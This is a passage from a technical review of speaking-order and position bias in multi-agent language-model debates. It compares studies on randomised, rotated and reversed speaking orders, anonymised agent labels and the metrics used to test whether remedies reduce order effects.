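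Four stories are also too few to rule out chance. If order had no effect, there would still be a one-in-six chance that the two stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first had the highest human accuracy. The study's much lower p-value (p < 0.001) comes from treating the 369 people as independent, although each judged one of the same four stories.

The same weakness affects another result in the study that seems to confirm an advantage for speaking first. People chose the side using a rhetorical trick 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. The researchers applied the tricks to both sides of every story, but these figures still reflect how often people chose the first side overall. If the culprit had a stronger case in the first two stories and the innocent suspect looked guiltier in the other two, people would choose the first side more often without favouring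 first speakers.

### People and models on the same debates

The models' verdicts showed almost the opposite pattern to the people's. The models chose the second speaker in 60% of their 408 verdicts. They were right 43% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 63% of the time when it spoke second. In the four plain debates, they were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 8 of 12 when it spoke second.

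If the culprit's case had been weaker in the last two debates for every kind of reader, the models should have done worse on them too. People and models may therefore have opposite position biases, or they may find different kinds of evidence convincing. The models also differed in which speaker they favoured. GPT-4.1 Mini chose the second speaker in 52 of 68 debates, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 50, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 44 and GPT-5.4 in 43. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 30 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27.

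Liu and colleagues used these models to select the debates, which complicates the comparison. They rewrote each version containing a rhetorical trick until at least one model moved towards the side using the trick and none moved away. This selection made the models look more responsive to the tricks than they would be on unselected debates. It shouldn't favour the first or second speaker overall, because both sides used the tricks equally often and the plain versions did not have to pass this test.

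The second speaker may have done no better with people because of how the researchers generated the speeches. The speeches appeared in turn, but the accusations were independent, and each rebuttal answered a fixed summary of the opponent's case. The second speaker therefore had no extra information and no extra rebuttal, which account for most of the advantage of speaking second in an ordinary sequential debate. If order did affect people's verdicts, the cause was probably where the speeches appeared in the transcript.

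The first speech may have been especially influential because it introduced the case. Both sides opened with a description of events that emphasised facts in their favour, and the reader had no other account to compare with the first one. The lack of an advantage for later evidence is not surprising, because people gave their verdict only after reading everything. In the criminal-case experiment by Qiao and Lagnado, that advantage appeared when people gave a judgment after every piece of evidence.

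A follow-up experiment could separate the effect of speaking order from the effect of the story without new speeches. The two speeches in each stage don't depend on each other's wording, so the researchers could swap them and still have a coherent debate. For each story, half the readers would see the culprit's accuser first and the other half would see the innocent suspect's accuser first. With the same 369 people, about 185 would read each order, and both groups would include all four stories.

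## Protocols that randomise or rotate the speakers

Finished speeches can be swapped only if they don't reply to each other. In a sequential debate they usually do, so the program has to set the speaking order before the agents write.

The simplest schedule shuffles the agents once at the start of each debate and keeps that order in every round. Another reshuffles them before each round. Rotation moves the first speaker to the end of the order after each round or each debate. The most thorough schedule runs a separate debate on the question for every possible speaking order. The table shows how much compute each schedule needs with three agents and four rounds.

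| Schedule | Debates per question | Messages per question | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random order per debate | 1 | 12 | The same agent opens every round |
| Fresh random order each round | 1 | 12 | An agent may speak twice in a row |
| Rotation between rounds | 1 | 12 | The agent that opens round one also opens round four |
| Rotation between debates | 3 | 36 | Agents keep the same neighbours, and three answers may conflict |
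| All permutations | 6 | 72 | Six answers may conflict |

Three or six rounds would avoid the extra opening in the third schedule. The number of debates needed to cover every order rises quickly, from six for three agents to 24 for four and 120 for five. Sachdeva and van Nuenen could run every order because they had at most three models in a debate. It takes fewer debates to try all the orders in a pilot and then settle on one, as *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* did.

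A researcher with many questions can also rotate the speaking order across questions without running extra debates. With 300 questions, the program shuffles the list and assigns each of the three rotated orders to 100 questions. Each agent then opens exactly 100 debates. If the order were drawn at random for each debate, that number would typically be off by about eight. Rotation balances the speaking order across the whole set, but each question is still debated in only one order.

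### Redrawing the order each round

The following pseudocode draws a new speaking order before each round. An optional rule reshuffles the order whenever the last speaker of one round would speak first in the next.

```
choose a different seed for each debate
start a random generator from the seed
previous_last = none

for round = 1 to R:
    repeat:
        order = shuffle(agents)
    until rule is off, or order[first] is not previous_last
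    save seed, round and order
    for each agent in order:
        message = agent's reply to the question and transcript
        add message to transcript
    previous_last = order[last]
```

To keep the same order throughout a debate, the program shuffles the agents before the loop instead of inside it. To rotate the order, it shuffles them once and then moves the first agent to the end before each later round.

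The seed is the number from which the random number generator produces its shuffles. If every debate starts from the same seed, every debate gets the same sequence of speaking orders, so the orders don't vary randomly across debates. The orders are worth saving along with the seed, because a software update may change the shuffle that a seed produces. Reusing the seed reproduces only the speaking order, and the models may still write different messages on a second run.

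With two agents, the optional rule against double turns means the order is randomised only once per debate. If A speaks before B in round one, B can't open round two, so A has to, and the same happens in every later round. A designer with two agents therefore has to choose between allowing double turns and letting the same agent open every round.

Redrawing the speaking order between rounds also achieves nothing in a debate that ends after one round. Many protocols stop as soon as the agents agree, and in the moral debates of Sachdeva and van Nuenen, the agents agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude spoke before GPT. Rotation between rounds has the same problem, because the later orders that should balance the first one are never used.

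### Studies that randomise the order

In their survey, Motger and colleagues cite two studies as examples of randomising turns to reduce ordering bias, not as tests of whether this works. In *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) shuffled the speakers once at the start of each debate. The other study, Ma's *Do Androids Question Electric Sheep?* (2025), is a simulation in which agents play historical philosophers.

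Choi and colleagues ran more than 2,500 debates on five contentious topics, such as universal basic income and the death penalty. Debaters argued for or against a proposal over three rounds. After each round, a neutral agent running on GPT-4o chose the debater it found most persuasive. The researchers tested whether the neutral agent would favour the side with more debaters, whether it would favour the side with the more capable model, and whether a larger majority would have a stronger effect. They treated speaking order as something to control rather than test.

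Randomising the speaking order didn't necessarily control for a position preference, however, because the sides were often unequal. In four scenarios, two debaters faced one opponent of similar capability. If the shuffle treats all three debaters alike, one of the pair speaks first in two thirds of debates, and one of them speaks last in two thirds. The neutral agent sided with the pair between 58% and 72% of the time. An agent that ignored the arguments and either always chose the last speaker or picked a debater at random would have sided with the pair about 67% of the time. The majority's apparent influence could therefore come from a preference for one speaking position, or simply from random choice among three debaters, two of whom were on the same side.

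The program could give sides of unequal size the same chance of opening and closing by putting the lone debater first in half the debates and last in the other half. With one debater on each side, an ordinary shuffle already balances the sides. In those debates, Choi and colleagues found that the neutral agent chose the larger model 74% of the time when that model argued for the proposal and 60% when it argued against, a difference that a balanced shuffle can't explain.

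Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, also shuffled the speakers to avoid effects from a fixed order. The paper compares what agents can see and how the program schedules them, but it has no fixed-order version to show what the shuffling changed.

### When a fixed order did better

The survey by Motger and colleagues cites one study that compares random and controlled speaking orders, *Beyond Frameworks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). There may be others, because the survey cites representative studies and its search ended in July 2025. It doesn't identify a clear comparison between one fixed order and an order redrawn every round. *Beyond Frameworks* describes its random condition only as a "randomized sequence", which could mean one draw per debate or one per round.

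Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o agents different pieces of information and had them discuss until they agreed, with a majority vote if they ran out of rounds. In the first task, five agents each saw one part of a hospital record, such as the medications or test results, and had to work out whether the patient had died, gone to a care facility, or gone home with or without support. In the second, each agent saw one piece of evidence about a factual claim, and only some of the evidence was relevant.

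The researchers also varied how much of the discussion the agents saw. In one version, each agent received the full text of the last round. In the other, it also received its own summary of the earlier rounds. The table shows accuracy as a percentage.

| Task and discussion history | Fixed order | Random order | Simultaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, last round | 57.8 | 45.2 | 50.7 |
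| Hospital records, last round and summary | 59.8 | 46.7 | 46.2 |
| Fact-checking, last round | 70.4 | 68.8 | 49.3 |
| Fact-checking, last round and summary | 84.4 | 77.9 | 81.4 |

The fixed order was more accurate than the random one in all four comparisons, by about 13 points on the hospital records and by 1.6 and 6.5 points in fact-checking. Wang and colleagues had included the random order to stop dominant agents from monopolising the discussion, but a dominant agent may have been useful on the hospital records.

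One of the five agents saw a summary of the patient's whole hospital stay and was right 60.8% of the time on its own. The other four scored between 33.7% and 41.2%. The fixed-order results are close to the best-informed agent's solo score, which could happen if the fixed order gave that agent a favoured position and the group followed it. If the group always followed the first speaker and that speaker were chosen at random, the group's accuracy would be the average of the five solo scores, 42.7%. The random-order results were only slightly higher, but they were also close to the 47.2% that a simple majority vote achieved, so they don't show that the first speaker controlled the answer.

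Wang and colleagues describe the fixed order only as a predefined sequence and don't say which agent speaks first. The experiment would be much easier to interpret if it had tried several fixed orders, because one that put the best-informed agent in a poor position might have done worse than the random order.

The smaller differences in fact-checking fit the same explanation. An agent with relevant evidence was right 88.7% of the time on its own, compared with 19.2% for an agent without it. But each agent's evidence changes with the claim, so unless the researchers arranged it by relevance, a fixed order wouldn't regularly favour the agents with useful evidence. The tables also give a single accuracy for each setting, with no measure of variation between runs, so the gap of 1.6 points could easily be chance.

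It would have made little difference to the hospital result whether the program redrew the random order each round. With a fixed order and no summaries, the discussions lasted 1.3 rounds on average, so at least 70% ended after one round. The random-order discussions averaged 1.65 rounds, so at least 35% ended before the program could have drawn a second order.

### What balance costs

In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, teams were more accurate when the strong agent opened (68.8%) than when it spoke last. If half the debates used each order, the strong agent's influence would average about 69.3% and team accuracy about 67.6%, which is about 1.2 percentage points lower than when the strong agent always opens.

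This calculation assumes that each debate keeps one of the two orders throughout and that about the same number of disagreements count towards influence under each order. It doesn't cover a full shuffle of three agents, which would put the strong agent in the middle a third of the time, a position Xu and colleagues didn't test. If accuracy with the strong agent in the middle falls between the accuracies for the other two positions, using one random order per debate would score between 67.2% and 68.0%.

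A designer can be sure of getting 68.8% only by knowing which agent is stronger. Without that knowledge, using one order for every question gives either 68.8% or 66.4%. Tossing a coin for each question gives about 67.6%, whichever agent is stronger. The expected accuracy is the same as for a blind guess, but the designer no longer risks putting the stronger agent last on every question.

A short test can often replace a guess about which model is stronger. Xu and colleagues point out that a designer can estimate relative ability by testing each model alone on sample questions. Their strong and weak models differed by 21 points on average, and 100 questions would nearly always be enough to identify the better of two such models. If the gap were only five points and the models' errors were independent, the designer would choose the wrong model about a quarter of the time with the same test.

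A designer who knows which model is better on average still doesn't know which one is right about a particular question. The hospital agents had the same underlying model, and one did better because it had more useful information. In fact-checking, the agent with the useful information can change from claim to claim, so a general ranking of the agents would be of little use. Balancing the speaking order is therefore safer unless something in the question shows which agent should speak first.

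Balancing the speaking order is also preferable when a debate is meant to compare the models, since each side then gets the favoured position equally often. The loss of accuracy matters little here because nobody is relying on the team's answers.

### Letting a ranking choose the order

An adaptive schedule decides during the debate who should speak early, to avoid the accuracy lost by balancing the order. If a ranking model chose between Xu and colleagues' two orders and put the strong agent first with probability *p*, expected accuracy would be about (66.4 + 2.35*p*)%. A ranking that is right half the time would match a coin toss, one that is right 80% of the time would reach 68.3%, and a perfect one would gain only 1.2 points over the coin toss.

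Zargari Marandi tested a schedule of this kind with three agents based on different models: Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (3 billion) and GPT-OSS (20 billion). The agents forecast how a world event would affect a measure of US core inflation. A fourth model, Mistral (7 billion), acted as judge. The debates had two rounds, and the study ran each protocol on 20 events with five random seeds, or 100 times in all. The "rank-adaptive" schedule works as follows:

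1. The agents answer in a random order in the first round.
2. The judge scores each answer from 1 to 5.
3. The program draws the next round's order at random, but gives agents with higher scores a better chance of an early turn.
4. It silences the lowest-ranked agent for that round.

The study measured convergence by how much the spread of the forecasts shrank:

consensus formation = 1 − (variance in the final round / variance in the first round)

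The score measured the decrease in variance and was set to 0 if the variance grew. The rank-adaptive schedule scored 0.647 on average, compared with 0.359 for the corresponding simultaneous debate without ranking (p < 0.001) and 0.434 for debate in which agents read earlier messages from the same round. Agents that never read each other's messages scored 0.325, so a score above zero doesn't require persuasion. Chance decreases in variance raise the average, and chance increases can't offset them.

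The faster convergence probably had little to do with speaking order. In the rank-adaptive version, as in the simultaneous one, agents read messages only from the previous round. The ranking first affects the order in round two, which is the last round, so nobody reads the messages written in that order. The ranking could therefore affect the result only by silencing an agent, unless it also changed how the program arranged the first-round messages in the prompts.

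Silencing can produce apparent agreement by itself. Suppose three agents forecast effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 percentage points. The judge silences the third, and the other two repeat their forecasts. No forecast has changed, but if the final variance includes only the agents that spoke, consensus formation is about 0.98. The experiment has no condition that changes the order without silencing anyone, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from dropping outliers.

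It also doesn't show whether the remaining forecasts were better, because Zargari Marandi measured agreement, references to other agents and variety of wording, but not forecasting accuracy. If the silenced agent was the only one with a good forecast, the schedule would score well on consensus while making the group's answer worse.

The judge therefore has considerable power over the outcome. Before the main experiment, Zargari Marandi tested the judge on five pairs of comments, and it picked the relevant comment every time. The irrelevant ones included remarks about hiking and a film soundtrack, so the test shows only that the judge could recognise completely off-topic comments. Choosing between two plausible forecasts is much harder, and one of the agents it had to rank was a larger model than the judge.

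In a sequential debate, the ranking would have more influence on what the agents write. If the judge prefers confident answers, confident agents would tend to speak early, and the others would read their answers before replying. Any first-speaker advantage would then add to the judge's preference. Putting the answer with the most agreement last in the text, as MADC does, carries a similar risk, though its ranking comes from the agents' agreement instead of a separate judge.

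Wang and colleagues gave even more control to a single model, called the instructor. It chooses who speaks and in what order, summarises the discussion, decides when to stop and selects the final answer. When agents spoke one at a time, this arrangement scored 58.8% on the hospital records and 85.4% in fact-checking, each within about a point of the best fixed-order result without an instructor. It also used about a third as many input tokens (the chunks of text a model reads) on the hospital records and about a fifth as many in fact-checking.

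When the instructor had the agents speak simultaneously, accuracy on the hospital records fell from 58.8% to 46.2%, though in fact-checking it rose slightly to 86.9%. Sequential turns seem to have helped with the hospital records, but this doesn't show that the instructor chose a good order. Testing that would require keeping the instructor and randomising the order, and Wang and colleagues used random orders only in discussions without an instructor.

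## Protocols that change how the transcript is shown

A program can also leave the speaking order unchanged and reorder the finished messages each time it builds a prompt. This needs no extra debates, and two readers can receive the same messages in different orders.

### One debate in two views

The table shows a sequential debate about the chest of gems, whose correct total is 595. A and B each speak twice, and A2 is A's message in round two.

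| Place in the text | Chronological view | Reverse-chronological view |
|---|---|---|
| Top | A1 gives a total of 455 | B2 checks the new sum and confirms 595 |
| Second | B1 objects that A forgot to double the emeralds | A2 accepts the objection and changes to 595 |
| Third | A2 accepts the objection and changes to 595 | B1 objects that A forgot to double the emeralds |
| Bottom | B2 checks the new sum and confirms 595 | A1 gives a total of 455 |

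The program adds each new message at the end of the transcript in the chronological view, and at the top, just below the question, in the reverse-chronological view. A reader that gives extra weight to the end of the text would favour B2 in the first view and A1 in the second, even though A1 contains a wrong answer that A has already withdrawn.

A program can also reverse the order of the rounds but keep the order of the messages within each round, which gives A2, B2, A1, B1. Each of B's messages then still follows the one it answers, but A2 comes before B1, the objection that prompted it.

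The simplest version of alternating views uses the chronological view in odd-numbered rounds and the reverse-chronological view in even-numbered ones. Another version gives different views to different readers in the same round. An even number of readers can be split equally between the views. With three readers, two have to share a view, so the program should choose at random which view gets the extra reader. Some programs already give readers different orders without trying to balance them. For example, *Let Models Speak Ciphers* puts each debater's own answer last.

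Shuffling within a round keeps the rounds in chronological order but randomises the order of messages in each one. Unlike reversal, it doesn't always leave the middle message in the middle. It suits simultaneous debate better than sequential debate, where it could put an objection above the mistake it addresses.

### The view at the final decision

Xu and colleagues use four rounds because agreement and accuracy had largely levelled off by then in a pilot. If a four-round debate alternates between views, starting with the chronological one, every agent writes its last answer after reading the transcript in reverse-chronological order. The majority vote counts only those answers, so every debate is decided under the reverse-chronological view, or under the chronological view if a fifth round is added.

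If debates stop as soon as the agents agree, those that end after one round finish in the chronological view, and those that need a second round finish in the reverse-chronological view. Easy questions would therefore tend to get the chronological view and harder questions the reverse-chronological view, so comparing accuracy between the views would partly measure difficulty.

Choosing the starting view at random solves both problems:

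```
start = chronological or reverse-chronological, at random

for round = 1 to R:
    if round is odd:  view = start
    if round is even: view = the opposite of start
    save round and view
    for each agent in order:
        message = agent's reply to the question and transcript in view
        add message to stored transcript
```

Each view now comes last in half of all debates on average, however long they run. The first reading is balanced in the same way, which matters for a model like GPT-4.1, which Sachdeva and van Nuenen found rarely changed a verdict once it had given one.

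For example, suppose a judge sides with the author of the bottom message in 60% of evenly matched debates between A and B. If A always opens and the judge always reads the newest message first, A's opening message is always at the bottom, so A wins 60% of the time. If the starting view is random, A wins 60% of the debates in one half and 40% in the other, or 50% overall.

As with a random speaking order, this balances the results over many debates but not within one. For a single question, the judge can read both views, which takes one extra reading. When agents vote, the program can ask each of them for two final answers, one under each view. Neither method balances the earlier rounds, because whichever view an agent read before writing has already shaped its message.

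### Panels that reverse the seats

The closest documented case is in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the extended version of a paper accepted at NeurIPS 2026. The experiment tested whether debate can correct judges who start with a false belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, with one copy defending the true statement and the other the false one.

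In the panel experiments, the judges were also language models, and the researchers gave each one a true or false belief about the general topic. On supersonic flight, for instance, a judge with the false belief would think that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The panels had three or seven judges, and one belief always had a majority of one. Each panel worked as follows:

1. Every judge reads the debate and gives its own verdict.
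2. In the first round of deliberation, the judges write down their main points simultaneously.
3. Every judge reads these messages in seat order, from judge 1 to the last judge, and writes a response.
4. Every judge reads both rounds, with the first in seat order and the second in reverse, and then gives a final verdict.

With three judges, the text they read before the final verdict presents the first round in the order 1, 2, 3 and the second in the order 3, 2, 1. Each judge's average place within a round is therefore 2. With seven judges, it is 4.

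The program also shuffles which beliefs go to which seats, using the debate's identifier as the seed. The researchers used each seating for two panels, one with a true majority and one with a false majority, that differed in only one judge's belief. This let them compare the two majorities without changing the message order.

This scheme reverses the seat order within each round but always shows the first round above the second. The judges in a round write simultaneously, so reversing their seats does not put newer messages first. A reverse-chronological view would put the second round on top. If a judge gives more weight to whichever round it reads last, reversing the seats does not correct that.

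The reversal also comes too late to affect the second-round messages. All the judges write these after reading only the first round, with judge 1 at the top, so any advantage this gives judge 1 can influence what they write. In the final text, judge 1 also has both the first and the last message, which is the weakness of any mirrored order. Shuffling the beliefs stops this from regularly favouring true or false beliefs, but it can still affect an individual panel.

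Carro and colleagues explain in Appendix D.2 that the reversal is meant to reduce primacy and recency effects, but they did not test whether it does. Neither that appendix nor the main or extended results include results for panels without the reversal.

In the same study, some panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges didn't have to reach a consensus. In these panels, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25.1% of the time during deliberation, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. A favoured seat is unlikely to explain this difference, because seats were shuffled regardless of what the judges believed. The judges seem to have been following the majority.

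### Swapping the arguments in the debates

The debates the panels read were also simultaneous. Carro and colleagues chose this format because their earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had found that the second speaker had an advantage in sequential debates. Like Khan and colleagues, they also presented every debate with the two arguments in each round swapped, again keeping the rounds in chronological order.

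Judges gave verdicts on both versions, so this swap shows how much order matters, which the reversal in the panels does not. The table gives the percentage of single judges' verdicts that were correct. The figures for the three small open models combine results from several ways of giving a judge its belief.

| Judge | True belief, true side shown first | True belief, true side shown second | False belief, true side shown first | False belief, true side shown second |
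|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.2 | 58.3 | 11.7 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7 | 53.4 | 39.8 | 22.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 71.6 | 19.8 | 27.1 | 7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.9 | 96.0 | 7.1 | 9.1 |

All three small models strongly favoured the side shown first, whichever belief they were assigned. Llama did so even without an assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 74.4% before it read the debate to 83.3% when the true side came first, but fell to 42.4% when the true side came second. Swapping the arguments changed whether Llama was right on at least 40.9% of the statements.

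Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect, so the reversal may have had little to correct in the single-model panels, which consisted entirely of copies of that model. This is uncertain because the researchers measured the order effect on debates between two sides, not on deliberations among judges. A panel of small models would be a harder test of the reversal.

### No test of true alternation

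Three searches of arXiv found no study testing a scheme that alternates between chronological and reverse-chronological views of a debate, though they could have missed one that appeared elsewhere or used different terms. Motger and colleagues list random, predefined, coordinator-chosen and simultaneous turns as ways to set the order of a debate, but these all determine when agents speak, not how a program later arranges what they wrote.

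The evidence for alternating views is indirect. Experiments show that moving finished messages can change a reader's answer, and swapping two independent arguments balances that effect across two readings. But neither result shows what happens when a model reads a whole conversation backwards, because messages in a conversation depend on each other.

### What reversal can't undo, and what it makes harder

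Changing how the transcript is shown affects how a reader weighs the messages, but not what the agents knew when they wrote them. If agent B copied agent A's mistake, reversing the transcript puts B's answer above A's, but B's answer still isn't independent support for A's.

Reversal also puts replies before the claims they answer. In the gem debate, the reader learns that A has accepted an objection before learning what the objection was. The same would happen with most rebuttals in a judged debate. To help the reader, the program can number the messages, mark which one each reply answers and add a note that the newest comes first. But these additions might change how the reader weighs the messages, so a fair comparison would include them in both views.

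Models can lose track of which information is current even when the transcript is in chronological order. *When Context Changes* (2026) tested them on dialogues in which a later message replaces an earlier value, and counted how often they answered with the old one. When its only help was a question that made the update explicit, a Qwen model gave the current value in only 44 of 600 dialogues. Reversing the transcript might help by putting the newest value at the top, or do harm by leaving the outdated value as the last thing the model reads. The paper's comparisons don't show which, because they kept the current value in the same place.

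### The cost of rereading

The reverse-chronological view can also take more computing. When a model reads a prompt, it calculates intermediate values for every token. *Learning Agent Execution for KV-Cache Management in Agentic Serving* (2026) describes how a system can store these values and reuse them if a later prompt begins with exactly the same text, called a shared prefix. The software looks for the longest matching prefix and skips the calculation for that part (*GraniKV*, 2026).

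A chronological transcript suits this method because each new message goes at the end, leaving the earlier text unchanged. *Capture the lifecycle* (2026) notes that successive calls to a model often share long prefixes for this reason. In a reverse-chronological transcript, each new message goes at the top, so the shared prefix ends just after the question and the model has to process all the older messages again.

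For a sequential debate with three agents and four rounds, we can count the messages the model must process over the 12 turns. We assume that all the agents use the same model and that any agent-specific instructions come after the transcript.

| View | Messages processed |
|---|---|
| Chronological throughout | 11 |
| Alternating, starting with reverse-chronological | 34 |
| Alternating, starting with chronological | 50 |
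| Reverse-chronological throughout | 66 |

The two alternating schemes differ because the last round has the longest transcripts, and the second scheme shows them in the view that takes more processing. If each agent's own instructions come first, the agents can't share a prefix, so the chronological total rises to 30, while the reverse-chronological total stays at 66. These counts exclude the processing needed to write the messages, which is the same in every row.

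The extra computation disappears if each prompt contains only the previous round, as in the protocol of *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, because all of those messages are new anyway. Shuffling within a round also adds little computation if the program draws one order for all readers and keeps it in later prompts. If it draws a separate order for each reader, the readers can't share most of the stored values.

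Reusing stored values for text that has moved is harder, because the values depend on the text that came before. *KVCOMM* (2025) found that the values for the same text can vary substantially between contexts, so copying them unchanged is unreliable. *LatentRemedy* (2026) gives an example in which an agent reused values from another agent's prompt, mistook the other agent's allocation for its own and chose the wrong answer. In a debate, reusing values to save compute when correcting the order effect could pass one side's instructions to the other, which would be a worse problem than the order effect itself.

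### Names that stay attached

Rearranging messages doesn't hide who wrote them. If every message carries a stable name, a reader can follow the same speaker in any order and keep deferring to that speaker. A label can also influence an agent just because the agent can use it to identify its own answer.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested removing the labels that tell an agent which answer is its own. In their standard prompt, an agent reads its own previous answer, marked as its most recent opinion, and then another agent's answer, marked as coming from someone else. The anonymised prompt labels the two answers "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2" and puts them in random order.

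The researchers looked at cases where the two answers differed. They called the share in which the agent adopted the other answer conformity, and the share in which it kept its own obstinacy. Their model treats an agent's belief in each answer as a number. After reading, the agent adds *w*(self) to the number for its own answer and *w*(peer) to the number for the other one, then picks an answer with probability proportional to the totals. This gives

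conformity − obstinacy = (difference in prior belief + *w*(peer) − *w*(self)) / sum of all the totals,

where the difference in prior belief is the number for the other agent's answer minus the number for the agent's own.

Suppose an agent starts with a score of 3 for each of two answers, then adds 1 to the score of its own answer and 3 to the score of the other agent's. The totals are 4 and 6, so it keeps its answer 40% of the time and switches 60% of the time, a gap of 0.2. If it gave both sources the same weight, the gap would be zero. Copies of the same model should have the same prior beliefs on average, so any gap that disappears when the labels are removed should come from the labels.

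Removing the labels reduced conformity (adopting the other agent's answer) relative to obstinacy (keeping one's own) in 18 of 20 comparisons, which covered five models and four sets of questions. The average absolute gap between the two rates fell from 0.23 to 0.07. The largest change was for Qwen2.5-32B on medical questions, where conformity fell from 80.0% to 51.2% and obstinacy rose from 19.2% to 48.8%.

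In one medical example, an agent correctly attributed a baby's diarrhoea to a temporary lack of lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar. With the labels, it reasoned its way to the same conclusion again but then switched to the other agent's wrong answer. Without them, it kept its correct answer.

But the anonymised prompt both removes the labels and randomises the order of the answers. In the standard prompt, the agent's own answer always comes first and the other agent's comes last, so a recency effect would also look like deference to others. This is a serious possibility for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models with the largest gaps, because Zhang and colleagues found that it nearly always agreed with whichever group of answers came last. Separating the two causes would take two more prompts, one that keeps the labels but randomises the order and one that removes the labels but keeps the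 order fixed.

Anonymising also didn't always bring the gap close to zero. For Llama 3.1 8B on the medical questions, the gap went from 0.151 in favour of the other agent's answer to 0.157 in favour of the agent's own. The labels can't explain a preference that remains after they are removed, so the cause must be chance or a factor not included in the model.

Reducing deference can also prevent useful corrections. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, anonymising cut the rate at which agents gave up a right answer for a wrong one by 64.3%, but it also cut the rate at which they corrected a wrong answer by 14.9%. The net effect is good if the agents start out right often enough, but a group that usually starts out wrong has fewer right answers to lose and more wrong ones to correct.

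Hiding names is harder in a longer debate. Agents often refer to each other by name, so the program would have to edit the messages as well as the labels. A judge also has to know which side each message supports. If the program also reverses the transcript, names are one of the few clues to which message answers which. Numbering the messages in the order the agents wrote them would preserve that information without names, but would reveal who spoke first if the speaking order is fixed.

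## How to test whether a remedy works

Suppose a judge always sides with the second speaker. Debaters A and B debate 1,000 questions, and a coin toss decides who speaks second each time, so each wins about 500 debates. A researcher who compares A's wins with B's will find no bias, even though speaking order decided every debate. The coin toss produces the even split, so the split can't show that the toss removed the judge's bias.

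Counting wins by speaking position reveals the order effect here, because the second speaker won all 1,000 debates. But this count can miss other order effects. If the first speaker always wins on half of the questions and the second speaker always wins on the other half, each position wins 50% of the time even though order decides every debate. To detect this, researchers have to run the same question in more than one order and check whether the outcome changes.

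Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, worked out how the two checks fit together when a model answers multiple-choice questions with the options in different orders. Their result carries over to debates between two sides. Suppose each question gets one debate in each order. Let *F* be the share of questions on which the winning side changes, and *q* the share of those changes in which the second speaker won both debates. On every other question, the same side wins from both seats, so the second seat wins one debate of the two. Therefore

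second speaker's win rate = 1/2 + *F* × (*q* − 1/2).

| Questions whose winner changes (*F*) | Changes in which the second speaker won both times (*q*) | Second speaker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 55% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 55% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% |

The first two rows have the same win rate, but order matters on four times as many questions in the second. The win rate in the third row looks perfectly fair.

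*A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) found the same pattern in a Llama model answering multiple-choice questions with and without written reasoning. Reasoning cut the spread in the model's accuracy across answer positions from 5.56 to 0.81. But reordering the options changed its answer on about 53% of questions with reasoning, compared with 55% without.

A remedy can make a model's accuracy depend less on the letter of the correct option without making its answers change less often. Ok and colleagues compared two remedies on open models. The first estimates how strongly a model prefers each answer letter and divides that preference out. The second asks each question in one order and in reverse, then combines the probabilities. Both roughly halved how much accuracy depended on the correct option's letter, but only the second reduced the number of questions on which answers changed, by about a third.

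### Four measures

No single measure covers everything a remedy might change. The table gives four, with their main blind spots.

| Measure | Formula | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate by seat | debates won from the seat / all debates | Advantages that cancel across questions |
| Difference in influence | influence when speaking first − influence when speaking last | Questions without an initial disagreement, and debates that end on a third answer |
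| Order sensitivity | flip rate after reordering − flip rate on a plain rerun | Which seat benefits, and whether the change helps |
| Accuracy | correct final answers / all questions | Changes between wrong answers, and gains and losses that cancel |

Win rate by speaking position is a suitable measure for debates with a judge. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* uses Khan and colleagues' definition of win rate, which is how often a judge picks a particular debater's answer. To measure the effect of turn order, wins are counted by position instead of by debater. Each side must speak in each position equally often, or the win rate will partly reflect which side had the easier case.

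Influence suits debates that produce a joint answer, and Xu and colleagues used it to measure a 21-point advantage for speaking first. However, it excludes debates that end on a third answer, and speaking order may affect how many do. Suppose the agents initially disagree on 100 questions. When the strong agent speaks first, 60 debates end on its answer, 20 on the weak agents' answer and 20 on something else. When it speaks last, the numbers are 45, 15 and 40. Influence is 75% in both cases, even though 15 fewer debates end on the strong agent's answer when it speaks last. Reporting the number of third answers would reveal the difference.

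Accuracy matters most to someone who wants the right answer, but it varies a lot by chance. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), three runs of the same debate setup scored 63%, 65% and 54%. Xu and colleagues found an average accuracy difference of only 2.3 points between their two speaking orders, over 40 cells. A researcher who ran one team once in each order could easily miss an effect of that size or see it reversed.

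Measuring accuracy is still necessary because an answer can be stable and wrong. When Ok and colleagues combined each order with its reversal, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions on which a model kept the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points. Among the questions where the answer stopped changing with order, about two in five ended up with a wrong answer. A test that measured only order sensitivity would count those as successes.

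### Why a plain rerun is necessary

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so some outcomes will change after reordering even if order has no effect. Rerunning the debate with nothing changed measures how many outcomes change for this reason.

The baseline, meaning how often answers change when the same order is repeated, can be large. Ok and colleagues tested three closed models on multiple-choice questions in four orders. GPT-6 Luna's answers differed 21.0% of the time between two different orders and 16.8% of the time when the order stayed the same, which leaves a difference of about four points. It changed its answer at least once across the four orders on 34.2% of the questions, but that figure overstates the order effect because it includes the baseline variation. For GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, reordering changed answers about as often as repeating the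 question did.

Both sides of the comparison need two runs. The 34.2% comes from four answers per question, which have more chances to differ than two do.

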